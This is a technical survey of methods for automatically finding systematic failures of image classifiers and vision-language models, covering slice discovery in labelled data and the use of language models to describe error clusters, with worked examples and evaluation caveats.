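# Automated discovery of systematic failures in multimodal models using language models and image generators

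## What automated failure discovery is and how its parts fit together

Automated failure discovery is the use of software to find kinds of input on which a machine-learning model fails. For models that work with images, the software usually chains several models together. A language model or a search procedure proposes a kind of picture that might cause errors, and an image generator or a search engine supplies pictures of that kind. The model under test (the target model) labels them or answers questions about them, and another model checks the answers. Developers want the process to produce a description of the failing inputs, such as "flies sitting on flowers", with an error rate. This helps them decide what data to collect and where to be careful about deploying the model, which a set of unrelated mistakes would not.

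### The models involved

The target model is either an image classifier or a vision-language model (VLM). An image classifier picks a label from a fixed list; many classifiers in this literature learned their labels from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. A VLM takes an image and a text, such as a question, and answers in text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a VLM into three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), often by cutting it into patches of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels and computing a vector for each. A language model reads and writes the text, and a fusion mechanism lets it use the visual information. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the part between the encoder and the language model is a small two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of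 visual features into one "visual token" of the size the language model expects. The language model has no access to the pixels, so it cannot recover a detail that the encoder drops.

An image-text encoder is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, that map both into the same space of vectors. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021. Its training pulls the vectors of a picture and its matching caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Closeness here usually means cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

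cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With such an encoder, a program can fetch the images nearest to a phrase or group similar images. The encoder can also fail. For example, it may give "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" nearly the same vector, which is called an embedding collision. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced MultiMon, a search method based on these collisions.

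An image generator produces a picture from a text instruction. Most generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the text. Some generators edit an existing picture in response to a command such as "make the road wet". A captioner describes a picture in words. A judge decides, in place of a person, whether the target model's answer is right. The judge may be another VLM, several VLMs whose agreement is treated as the correct answer, or an object detector, which looks for a named object and gives a confidence score for its presence.

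### What counts as a systematic failure

An individual failure is one input on which the target model is wrong. Every model has some, and a single one says little about what will happen on the next picture. A systematic failure is a describable kind of input on which the model is wrong much more often than elsewhere. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, take the term apart word by word: "error" means a high probability of misclassification within the group, and "systematic" means that a large share of the group has some concept in common that a person would recognise. Written out, a set S of inputs that a description in words picks out is a systematic failure if

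P(error | S) ≥ τ  and  P(error | S) ≫ P(error)

where τ is a threshold that the tester chooses and P(error) is the overall error rate.

For example, a model might err on 50 of 1,000 test images, an error rate of 5%. If 40 of the 1,000 images show stop signs partly covered by snow and the model errs on 20 of them, its error rate on those images is 50%, ten times the average. It makes the other 30 mistakes on the remaining 960 images, an error rate of about 3%. The overall accuracy of 95% does not show that 4% of the images produce 40% of the errors.

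Words must be able to pick out S, because otherwise anyone could collect all 50 misclassified images, call them a set and report an error rate of 100%. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that a random set of misclassified images has a high error rate, but the images are unlikely to have anything in common. Researchers call a subset whose members share a property a slice, and a slice with a high error rate an error slice. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) say a useful slice has to be both underperforming and coherent. Their example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Such models have learned to rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain yet, where a miss could be fatal. This slice is coherent because a physician immediately understands "collapsed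 lung, no drain".

Papers differ on what they compare a group's failure rate with. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) and *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) use the failure rate over all images. Eyuboglu and colleagues use the rate over everything outside the group and require a minimum gap (in the example above, 50% against 3%). Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, compare only within a class, for example flies on flowers with flies in general. Metzen and colleagues subtract the error that no classifier could avoid, because some pictures are ambiguous to anyone. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, use only the absolute threshold τ and estimate the failure probability as the share of wrong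 answers over m sampled scenes. A kind of picture that raises the error rate from 0.5% to 4% would be reported under the relative definitions but not under a threshold of 50%.

Small samples can also make a group look like a systematic failure by chance. Two errors in a group of four also make 50%, but a model with a true error rate of 5% will make at least two errors in four about 1.4% of the time, so a program that tries a thousand such groups should expect around 14 of them by chance. Gao and colleagues warn that clusters of test errors can overfit to a few mispredicted images in this way. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites a related finding that models that fail on a discovered slice often do fine on the complete slice for the same concept. As one remedy, *GH-ESD* (2025) scores how strongly each image matches the proposed description and keeps the description only if errors become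 more likely as the score rises. For example, if snow on stop signs causes the errors, the model should make more mistakes on signs with more snow.

### Why fixed benchmarks miss these groups

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with known answers, and its designers decide in advance what to include. POPE, a widely used test of whether VLMs report objects that are absent, covers the 80 object types of the COCO image collection. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) argues that this coverage understates the problem, because people ask VLMs about far more than 80 types of object and the false reports occur in contexts nobody would guess. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that people who design tests by hand tend to ask about the salient objects in a picture and overlook the small ones.

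The size of a test set matters as much as the choice of images in it. If one picture in 10,000 belongs to a subgroup, a test set of 1,000 will most likely contain none. Metzen and colleagues point out that rare subgroups are the worst ones to miss, because models fail most on what was rare in training, and a rare subgroup can become common when the model is used in a new setting. Combinations of features are even harder to cover. Chaudhary and colleagues count about a billion possible combinations of only 30 yes-or-no features of a street scene, and no test set contains an example of each.

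Gao and colleagues note that a benchmark also becomes less useful as models approach a perfect score on it, because few errors remain to group. Even a good benchmark usually produces only a handful of scores. In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) observe that such scores can hide opposite shifts on different slices of the data. People have usually checked the answers in a fixed benchmark, though. A pipeline that doesn't use one has to get its correct answers from another source, and this causes much of the difficulty in the field.

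### The stages and the choices at each

Most pipelines have five stages, though the order varies:

1. Propose a kind of input that might defeat the target model.
2. Obtain images of that kind.
3. Run the target model on them.
4. Verify which of its answers are wrong.
5. Describe what the failures have in common.

Wiles and colleagues went through all of these steps to find failures of a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. They prompted an image generator for "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and found that the classifier got 0.48% of the results wrong. A captioner then described the misclassified pictures, one of which showed a fly in focus on a yellow flower against a green background. They treated each caption as a hypothesis, using it to generate new pictures and measuring the failure rate on them, and then tested its sentences one at a time to see which mattered. "It is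 on a flower" alone raised the failure rate to 4.11%. The specific mistake of calling the fly a bee became roughly 500 times more frequent, rising from 0.0014% to 0.72%. They sampled until they had 20 such mistakes, which at the lower rate means about 1.4 million generated images, so measuring the baseline took far more images than testing the hypothesis. They also found similar failures on real photographs from Google Image Search, which makes it less likely that the generator alone caused them.

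Pipelines differ in three choices, the first of which is whether to rely on labelled data. Labels make verification simple, because the program only has to compare the model's answer with the label. Domino works this way, as does *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which adds reports and patient metadata to medical images. But these methods can only find groups that somebody has already collected and labelled. Some developers combine labelled data with testing that doesn't rely on it. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a pipeline for a small VLM that first mines labelled data for verified mistakes and then has a stronger VLM stress-test the small one, keeping a catalogue of weaknesses with a severity score for each.

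The test images can come from an image generator, a driving simulator or a search for real photographs. A generator can produce combinations that no existing collection contains, and the prompt doubles as a label, provided the image matches it. A simulator gives more certainty about what is in the scene but covers only what its makers modelled. Real photographs are free of generator artefacts, but a search can return only what someone has photographed and put online, and a judge then has to work out what each picture contains.

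The last choice is between fixed and adaptive proposals. In Metzen and colleagues' fixed approach, an expert lists attributes such as colour, background and weather beforehand, and the program tests combinations of them. The coverage is predictable, but the model handles many of the tested images without trouble. An adaptive method uses earlier answers to decide what to try next. In Gao and colleagues' user study with 40 participants, people found close to twice as many failing images when the tool adapted its suggestions to earlier failures. However, adaptive search can get stuck finding the same kind of failure repeatedly.

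| Work | Where proposals come from | Images | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyuboglu and colleagues | clusters of errors | real, labelled | dataset labels |
| Wiles and colleagues | captions of earlier errors | generated | the prompt |
| Gao and colleagues | a person, helped by GPT-3 | real, from a web collection | the person |
| Metzen and colleagues | combinations of listed attributes | generated | the prompt |
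| Augustin and colleagues | a language model, or images optimised to mislead | real, from a web collection | an object detector |
| Liu and colleagues | a trained auditor model | original, generated and edited | agreement among other VLMs |
| Jain and colleagues | a trained questioner model | real | another VLM |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | search over scene features | mainly simulated | rules applied to the known scene |

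Verification needs care because many tests alter an input and count any change in the output as a failure, even though the alteration may also have changed the right answer. Rewording a question can change its meaning, and editing a picture can make a true statement about it false. In *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026), the judge therefore first decides, without seeing the target model's output, whether the altered input keeps its original answer, and then assesses the output. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the candidate failures, and human labels agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of a sample of the reported ones, depending on the task.

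That last figure is the precision of discovery, the share of reported failures that are real. Even with this check, roughly one report in ten or twenty is false. Coverage, the share of the target model's real systematic failures that a method finds, is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of those failures. Transfer is the rate at which inputs that make one model fail also make another fail.

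### A short history

Clustering methods for finding weak slices of image data existed by 2020 and 2021, but a person had to interpret the images they returned. In March 2022 Domino used CLIP-style vectors both to find the clusters and to name them. By the end of that year Wiles and colleagues had replaced the labelled test set with an image generator and a captioner, and Gao and colleagues had paired a person with GPT-3 to search five billion web images. Metzen and colleagues applied combinatorial testing to generated images in March 2023. Later that year MultiMon used GPT-4 to read lists of colliding sentences, state what they had in common and write new examples, all without labelled data. In March 2025 DASH searched real web images fully automatically. Until then, the proposing model had generally been used without further training. In December 2025 Liu and colleagues trained a VLM by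 reinforcement learning to produce questions and images that make a particular target model fail, and Jain and colleagues did the same for questions in April 2026. A month later Chaudhary and colleagues introduced a guided search through simulated scenes. *VLTest*, from October 2026, looks for failures that appear only when image and text change together.

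## Finding weak subgroups in labelled data

Slice discovery starts from a validation set, a collection of labelled images that developers kept out of training. Running the target model on it shows which images the model gets wrong, and slice discovery then sorts these errors into groups that have something in common. The labels help little, because they record that an image shows a bear but not that the bear is white or behind a fence. Most methods therefore compare images by their embeddings, the vectors that a network computes for them, and look for regions of the vector space where errors are frequent. A newer approach has a VLM write down the missing details, then counts the errors for each combination.

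### Clustering images, labels and predictions together

The simplest method adds the target model's loss on each image (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) to the image's embedding as one more coordinate, then runs a standard clustering algorithm. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often misses the weak groups, probably because a single coordinate has little influence among hundreds. Their method, Domino, gives the errors a separate weight.

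Domino first embeds every image with CLIP. If the vectors have more than about 256 coordinates, it compresses them to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as if they came from a number of hidden groups. Each group j has a share πⱼ of the data and a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of embeddings with mean μⱼ and covariance Σⱼ. It also has two sets of frequencies, pⱼ for the true labels and p̂ⱼ for the target model's predictions. For images with embedding zᵢ, label yᵢ and prediction ŷᵢ, the fit maximises the log-likelihood

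ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ · N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Σⱼ) · pⱼ(yᵢ)^γ · p̂ⱼ(ŷᵢ)^γ

The product is large when the image lies near the centre of the group and its label and prediction are both common in that group. The fitting algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between computing the probability that each image belongs to each group and recalculating every group's centre, spread and frequencies from the images, weighted by those probabilities.

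The exponent γ sets how much weight labels and predictions get relative to appearance. Suppose two groups are equally common and contain the same labels, and an image's embedding fits group A 100 times better than group B. The target model's prediction for this image occurs in 20% of A and 80% of B, which favours B by a factor of 4. With γ = 1, the image has a 96% probability of belonging to A. With γ = 10, the factor becomes 4¹⁰, about a million, and the image almost certainly belongs to B. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. They advise users to lower γ when the groups look incoherent and to raise it when the target model does well on them.

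Domino fits 25 groups, some of which consist of correct answers, and keeps those with the largest value of

Σ_c |p̂ⱼ(c) − pⱼ(c)|

where c runs over the classes. This score compares how often each class occurs among the predictions and among the labels, so it works only if a group contains one type of error. In a yes-or-no task, a group of 50 false positives and 50 false negatives has half "yes" and half "no" in both columns and scores zero, although every answer in it is wrong. Domino avoids such mixtures by starting each group with images from one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts every pairing of true label and prediction. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from ordinary clusters of embeddings instead, the groups mixed different types of error. A last step, which the next section covers, finds a phrase for each group.

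However, a high γ makes the error rates misleading. Group membership then depends heavily on whether the target model was wrong, so the error rate inside a group doesn't estimate the error rate on that kind of picture. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a method returns only the 10% that the classifier gets wrong, a developer could conclude that it fails on all pictures of zebras with people. Measuring the error rate on a fresh sample of such pictures avoids this mistake.

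### Drawing a line between right and wrong answers

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a direction along which a class becomes harder. They take the CLIP embeddings of all validation images of one class and mark each image +1 if the target model was right and −1 if it was wrong. A linear support vector machine (SVM) then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets while tolerating some points on the wrong side. Its output for an embedding z is

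h(z) = w · z + b

The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and gives the direction of the failure. Images with the most negative values of h are the most typical of what the target model gets wrong. Errors are usually rarer than correct answers, so training gives both sets equal total weight.

The SVM's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the +1 and the −1 images) also measures how systematic the errors are. If the errors have nothing in common that CLIP encodes, the SVM can't predict them on images it has not seen, and this score stays near 0.5. Jain and colleagues tested this with a model that tells old faces from young ones, trained on a set with four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. The score rose as they made this imbalance stronger. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the SVM marked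 as likely errors.

They also applied the method to chest X-rays, where they had planted nothing. Among X-rays without effusion (fluid around the lungs), 38% were anterior-posterior images, which doctors can take when the patient is too ill to stand. These images made up 55% of the target model's errors and 60% of the images the SVM flagged, although the SVM had no information about the patient's position. The target model may therefore be using position as a sign of illness.

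Using one flat boundary per class keeps the result simple, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds the most prominent failure and doesn't separate several. It could even miss two severe failures. If a classifier fails on very pale cats and very dark cats, the errors lie at opposite ends of one axis with the correct answers between them, so no single flat boundary across that axis separates the errors from the correct answers. Domino could put the two kinds of cat in separate groups.

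### Searching the classifier's own representation

Neither of these methods needs access to the inside of the target model. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, use its last hidden layer, the vector from which the classifier computes its answer. Their method places a soft-edged sphere in this space and moves it to where the losses are highest. An image with representation xᵢ gets the weight

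kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where μ is the centre of the sphere and a larger τ makes it narrower. With ℓᵢ as the loss on image i, an optimiser looks for the μ and τ that maximise the weighted average loss:

Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ, subject to Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S

Without the minimum size S, the best sphere would contain only the single worst image. The search starts with a sphere around the whole dataset and gradually lets it shrink. To find further weak regions, the program lowers the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again.

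For a model that predicts perceived gender from photographs of faces, the first five spotlights contained side views, young children, faces in shadow, black faces in poor light and Asian faces. The program had no labels for age, race or pose. The images with the highest individual losses, by contrast, were an unstructured mixture of blurred, covered and badly framed faces. d'Eon and colleagues tried spotlight sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data and chose 2% for images, because smaller spotlights showed no common theme and larger ones were too broad.

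PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced, also uses the classifier's representation but compresses it to two numbers per image. It handles one class at a time, adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third number and fits a mixture of Gaussians to the resulting points. Because the confidence is one of only three coordinates, it has a real influence on the clusters, so PlaneSpot largely avoids the problem that γ addresses in Domino. It ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster with 20 errors in 40 images scores 10, while one with 4 errors in 4 images scores 4 and one with 30 errors in 300 images scores 3.

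### How the embedding limits what the methods can find

Clustering can only group images that the embedding places close together. One argument for using the target model's own representation is that it contains what the model relies on. Plumb and colleagues found that PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use this representation, depended less on which visual features defined a weak group than Domino and another method that used other networks. But a model that has fitted its training set perfectly may have memorised the few older women in it one by one. Jain and colleagues suggest that the vectors of older women in training and test images then differ too much to form a consistent pattern, and their method worked less well in the model's own space.

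Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the choice of embedding by swapping embeddings while keeping Domino's clustering. They used classifiers with known weak groups and measured what share of the top ten images in a discovered group belonged to the matching known group. On photographs, this share was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the classifier's own representation than with CLIP. BiT, an image-only encoder, did as well as CLIP in this test but scored 9 points lower when they simulated the classifier's predictions, so it's unclear how much CLIP's training on text contributes.

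The disadvantage of the classifier's own representation was much smaller when a misleading correlation caused the errors, since a classifier that uses the sky to recognise birds has to encode the sky. But d'Eon and colleagues expect Spotlight to work poorly on a model that separates land birds from water birds by their background. Such a model would place a land bird photographed over water among the water birds, most of which it classifies correctly, so there may be no region where errors dominate. Domino also uses the labels and predictions, which distinguish the two kinds of bird. For failures caused by misleading correlations, however, Eyuboglu and colleagues got better results by simply sorting the images by their cell in the confusion matrix. If a classifier mistakes any sky for a bird, its false positives are mostly empty skies already, so clustering them adds little.

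An outside encoder also has to suit the images. Plumb and colleagues found that Spotlight did better than Domino on computer-drawn shapes but worse on photographs, and they attribute the reversal partly to CLIP's training on photographs. For chest X-rays, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own encoders on pairs of X-rays and radiologists' reports. A hospital would need a similar collection to do the same.

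### Writing the attributes first

Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, argue that embedding spaces like CLIP's mix many properties, so clusters often don't match anything a person would name. In their method, a GPT model first describes every image using a fixed set of terms, and the program then looks for combinations of terms whose images produce many errors.

HiBug2 describes each image using attributes, such as "object pose", and tags, which are their possible values, such as "sitting". To find attributes on which a dataset varies, it prompts the GPT model to describe the differences between pairs of images. It also prompts the model to list what makes the task hard, such as features that could blur the boundary between two similar classes. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as its sharpness. For each attribute, the GPT model first drafts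 a list of tags without reference to the data, then extends it using a sample of validation images and assigns one tag per attribute to every image. The earlier version, HiBug, took its tags from the data without such a list and produced "young", "teens" and "12" as separate ages, which splits similar images between slices. With 50 parallel requests, HiBug2 takes about 30 minutes to process 10,000 images, and tagging takes up nearly all of that time. Developers can reuse the tags for every model they later test on the same data.

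A slice in HiBug2 is any combination of tags, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 30 attributes of four tags each, there are about 260,000 combinations of three tags and 7 million of four. HiBug2 keeps the search manageable in four steps:

1. Count the images for every single tag and discard tags with fewer than 10 images.
2. Join surviving slices that differ in only one attribute to form slices with one more tag.
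3. Discard every new slice with fewer than 10 images, or with a parent slice that did not survive, and repeat from step 2.
4. For each target model, remove slices on which it does better than on the parent slice, because the extra tag doesn't help to explain the errors.

The program can safely discard a combination of tags with too few images because adding a tag never increases the number of images. If eight white bears are too few, the program needn't count white bears that are sitting. It couldn't safely discard combinations by accuracy in the same way, because a model can do well on white bears overall and still fail on the sitting ones. The procedure was about 115 times faster than checking every combination for slices with three tags, and 510 times faster for slices with four.

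Chen and colleagues count a slice as an error slice if performance on it is at least 0.2 below overall performance. With three tags per slice, they found 499 error slices for CLIP, 384 for BLIP (another image-text model) and 1,086 for a ResNet18 classifier. These numbers come from only five ImageNet bear classes, one of them teddy bears. Some slices are informative. BLIP, for example, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as the iron fence of a zoo, a pattern that would not be visible from the bear's attributes alone.

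The 499 slices represent fewer than 499 separate faults. Many share two of their three tags, and when Chen and colleagues retrained the ResNet18 on 20 images from one slice, its accuracy also rose on overlapping slices. Some slices will also be chance results, as with the small groups in the previous section. A classifier that is right on 78% of all images and has no weak groups will get at least five wrong in a random set of ten about 5% of the time, which is enough to count as an error slice under this definition.

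Tags also don't capture relations well. "Bicycle" and "car" can both apply to a picture without showing which one hides the other. *GH-ESD* therefore replaces combinations of tags with sentences that a language model proposes, and a VLM checks each sentence against the marked region around an object. It also counts errors per object, whereas HiBug2 counts them per image and so can't match a mistake on one pedestrian to that pedestrian's surroundings. On a collection of detection failures that experts had grouped by hand, an average of 73% of GH-ESD's top ten results for a slice were correct, compared with 63% for a baseline.

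### Subgroups that are small or missing

All of these methods need several errors of the same kind to detect a pattern. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class, so a Spotlight spotlight of 2% covers at least 1,000 images from 20 or more classes and can't isolate a failure within one class. The spotlights that d'Eon and colleagues found there were therefore broad, such as tools, dogs or green plants that often had an animal hidden among them. HiBug2 discards groups of fewer than 10 images. Domino has no fixed minimum, but Eyuboglu and colleagues found that rare groups were generally harder to recover than other kinds of group, whichever embedding they used.

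Plumb and colleagues planted one to three weaknesses in each of their test models, and every method found a smaller share of them as the number rose. They attribute a significant part of the misses to merging, where a method reports two separate weaknesses as one group. In their tests on drawn shapes and photographs, rarer weaknesses were also harder for every method to find, except for Spotlight on the drawn shapes. A real model probably has more than three weaknesses, and most will be less clear-cut than planted ones.

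Clustering can't find a subgroup that has no images in the validation set. HiBug2 can guess at such subgroups because its tags can form combinations that no image in the set has. It uses two techniques. The first takes a known error slice and replaces one of its tags with the most similar tag of the same attribute, as measured by CLIP's text vectors. If a detector misses pedestrians in black clothes, for instance, HiBug2 might propose pedestrians in dark blue clothes. The second gives a GPT model the list of attributes and tags and asks which combinations are likely to be hard. The second technique uses no information about the target model, so its guesses reflect what is hard for vision models in general.

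Chen and colleagues then measured how far performance on the predicted slices fell below the overall level:

| Task | Replacing a tag | Asking a GPT model |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −7.6% | −18.4% |
| Estimating body poses | −34.5% | −27.2% |
| Object detection | −64.6% | −18.0% |

The introduction to *HiBug2* attributes the 64.6% drop to classification models, but according to the results it belongs to object detection, which is measured by how well predicted boxes overlap with the true ones. For classification, the larger of the two drops is 18.4%. These are averages over 20 to 100 predicted slices per task, so they show that the predicted slices tend to be harder than average, but not how many are systematic failures. The predictions are also limited to the list of attributes, so if none describes the camera angle, HiBug2 will not propose bears seen from above. A predicted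 slice remains a guess until someone obtains images of it, and the labelled set by definition contains none.

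## Turning clusters of errors into descriptions in words

A cluster of errors is only a list of images, and to collect more of the same kind, a developer needs to know what they have in common. People can work this out by looking, but Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VISLIX* that this is slow and that experts may explain the same images differently. Programs do it in one of three ways: they choose the closest phrase from a fixed list, have a language model summarise captions of the images, or contrast the errors with images that the target model got right.

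### Choosing the closest phrase

A program can use an image-text encoder to describe a cluster in words. It averages the embeddings of the cluster's images, embeds every phrase on a prepared list and returns the phrase with the highest cosine similarity to the average. Domino names its groups with CLIP, using phrases built from templates. For a cluster of misclassified bears, the closest phrase might be "a photo of a bear", which also describes the bears that the model classified correctly. To avoid this, the program can first subtract the average embedding of all bear images from the cluster's average, which leaves a vector that points towards what is unusual about the cluster.

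This subtraction doesn't always give a meaningful result. In *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) subtracted the average embeddings of two sets of images and had a language model turn the result into a phrase. The top phrase scored 68% when the sets differed mainly in style, such as paintings and photographs, but only 12% on subtle differences, such as people practising yoga and people meditating. They explain that subtracting "a dog" from "clip art of a dog" leaves "clip art", but subtracting "dog" from "cat" leaves nothing that has a name.

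A fixed list also has to contain the right phrase. If it includes "a bear in a zoo" but not "a bear behind a fence", the program will return the zoo phrase even if the fence causes the errors.

### Summarising captions

A language model can describe a cluster of errors without choosing from a preset list of phrases. In the simplest version, a captioning model describes each image, and the language model summarizes what the captions have in common. MultiMon prompts GPT-4 in a similar way, but with colliding sentences instead of captions.

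A general caption may leave out the detail that matters, so VISLIX asks about each error. It works on object detectors, which draw a box around every object they find. Their errors are false positives (a box without a matching object) and false negatives (an object without a matching box). VISLIX clusters these errors and then explains each cluster in five steps:

1. Crop the image to the region of the error, and again to a region twice that size to show the surroundings.
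2. Have LLaVA, a VLM, answer fixed questions about the object, the scene, the weather and the lighting.
3. Have GPT-3.5 generate up to ten follow-up questions, which LLaVA answers.
4. Have GPT-3.5 write an explanation of this one error from all the answers.
5. Discard the explanations that differ most from the rest, and have GPT-3.5 summarise the others.

Six specialists in driver assistance and autonomous driving tried the system. According to its summary of one cluster of errors, a car detector mistook trucks and aeroplanes at airports for cars and missed cars behind luggage carts. The specialists who examined the cluster agreed, although one also found cars that the detector had recognised correctly but the labeller had missed. Two of the six said explanations could be superficial.

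Some explanations were also wrong. According to one summary, a dog detector mistook towels, pillows and furniture for parts of a dog, but Yan and colleagues think these objects more likely hid part of the dog. Most explanations of the individual errors correctly mentioned that the detector found only part of the dog, so GPT-3.5 probably introduced the mistake when it combined them. In another cluster, the chairs were tiny, but the summary attributed the errors to fabric, spheres and wigs that looked like chairs. Adding the size of the detection to the prompt didn't solve the problem.

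When prompted for the most likely reason for an error, the language model generates one even if the question makes no sense. In one case, its explanation was that a person detector mistook a sleeping baby girl for a person, probably because of a blanket and dim light. A baby is a person, so the real problem must be a badly placed bounding box or a missing label.

### Contrasting errors with correct answers

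A summary of errors can also list things that are just as common among correct answers. One of the specialists suspected that snow caused errors and searched VISLIX for cars in snowy weather. The resulting slice had 13 errors, and its precision of 0.38 and recall of 0.27 imply only three correct detections. However, VISLIX searches explanations, which exist only for errors, and adds correct detections to a slice only if their embeddings are close to one of its errors. The slice may therefore leave out many cars in snow that the detector found correctly.

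VisDiff, introduced by Dunlap and colleagues, takes two sets of images, A and B, and looks for descriptions that are true more often of images in A. When it is used to describe failures, A contains the images the model got wrong and B contains those it got right. A captioner describes 20 random images from each set, and GPT-4 proposes ten differences based on the captions. VisDiff repeats this process three times with new samples, because a single sample may miss some differences. Some proposed differences will hold only in the samples, so VisDiff then uses CLIP to check every proposal against all the images.

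For an image x and a description y, let v(x, y) be the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. VisDiff ranks descriptions by their AUROC, which is the probability that a random image from A matches the description better than a random image from B:

score(y) = P( v(a, y) > v(b, y) ), with a drawn from A and b from B

A description's score is the fraction of pairs, each made of one error and one correct answer, in which the error is more similar to the description. Ties count as half. Suppose three errors have similarities of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.22 to "dogs on grass", and three correct answers have 0.25, 0.21 and 0.20. The error has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs, so the score is 0.89. A useless description scores about 0.5. VisDiff also discards descriptions for which a t-test finds no significant difference between the two sets.

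Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. GPT-4 compared each description with the known difference and gave it 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and its scores correlated at 0.80 with the average of four people's. For the 150 pairs of photographs they collected from the web, the results were:

| Difficulty | Example | Top description | Best of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
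| Easy | dogs or cats playing in a park | 88% | 99% |
| Medium | SUVs or sedans on a road | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | people practising yoga or meditating in the mountains | 61% | 80% |

Without the CLIP ranking, the results on the hard pairs fell to 54% and 68%. Some of the remaining mistakes come from captions, which, for example, described cupcakes too generally to distinguish buttercream from fondant. Others come from CLIP, which handles positions such as "to the left of the couch" poorly and sometimes ranks overly narrow descriptions too high. For birds and aeroplanes in the sky, it ranked "seagulls in flight" above "birds in flight".

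Real errors are harder to describe than these pairs, for two reasons. First, some of the errors in a cluster will have other causes. When Dunlap and colleagues imitated this by swapping about 30% of the images between the sets, the score for the top description on the hard pairs fell from 63% to 49%. Second, errors and correct answers usually differ in several respects, whereas they built each pair to differ in only one, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether VisDiff can pick the one that explains the errors.

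A high rank also doesn't mean that the failure is severe. When Dunlap and colleagues compared the shared errors of two ImageNet classifiers with their correct answers, the top descriptions were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects". They then used an object detector to find the images with people. ResNet-50 was wrong on 32.8% of these images and 30.0% of the others. For the larger ResNet-101, the difference was 3.6 percentage points. The description identified a real weakness, but one too small to count as a systematic failure under most definitions in this field.

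### Testing a sentence on every object

GH-ESD, from researchers at Apple, also proposes descriptions and then tests them, but it tests whether errors become more frequent as a description fits better. These descriptions, or hypotheses, come from two sources. A language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) receives a short account of the task and lists situations that could cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". Separately, a VLM describes marked regions in a sample of the images. The language model finds attributes that recur in the VLM's output, such as what is hiding an object, and turns them into hypotheses such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

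A smaller VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then receives an image, the coordinates of one object or error, and a hypothesis, and has to answer yes or no. GH-ESD uses the raw scores z that the model assigns to the two words:

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0, the match c is 0.88. On part of the test data, computing c from these scores gave an average precision of 0.47, compared with 0.23 when asking the VLM for a number.

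For each hypothesis, the program keeps the objects with c above 0.5 and sorts them by c. It moves a window along this list and fits a line to the errors in each window, with c on the horizontal axis. It accepts the hypothesis if the slope in any window is above 0.2. "Suitcases that will not close" passed this test. "Very distant cars" failed because the errors did not rise consistently with c.

Taking the steepest slope makes the test lenient. Suppose a window contains five objects with matches from 0.91 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01, and the detector is wrong only on the two best matches. The slope is 30, far above the threshold, although two errors placed at random among five objects would fall on the two best matches one time in ten. *GH-ESD* also reports a stricter version, which requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. It did about as well, with an F1 score (which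 combines precision and recall) of 0.78 compared with 0.77 for the lenient version, and stayed stable after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

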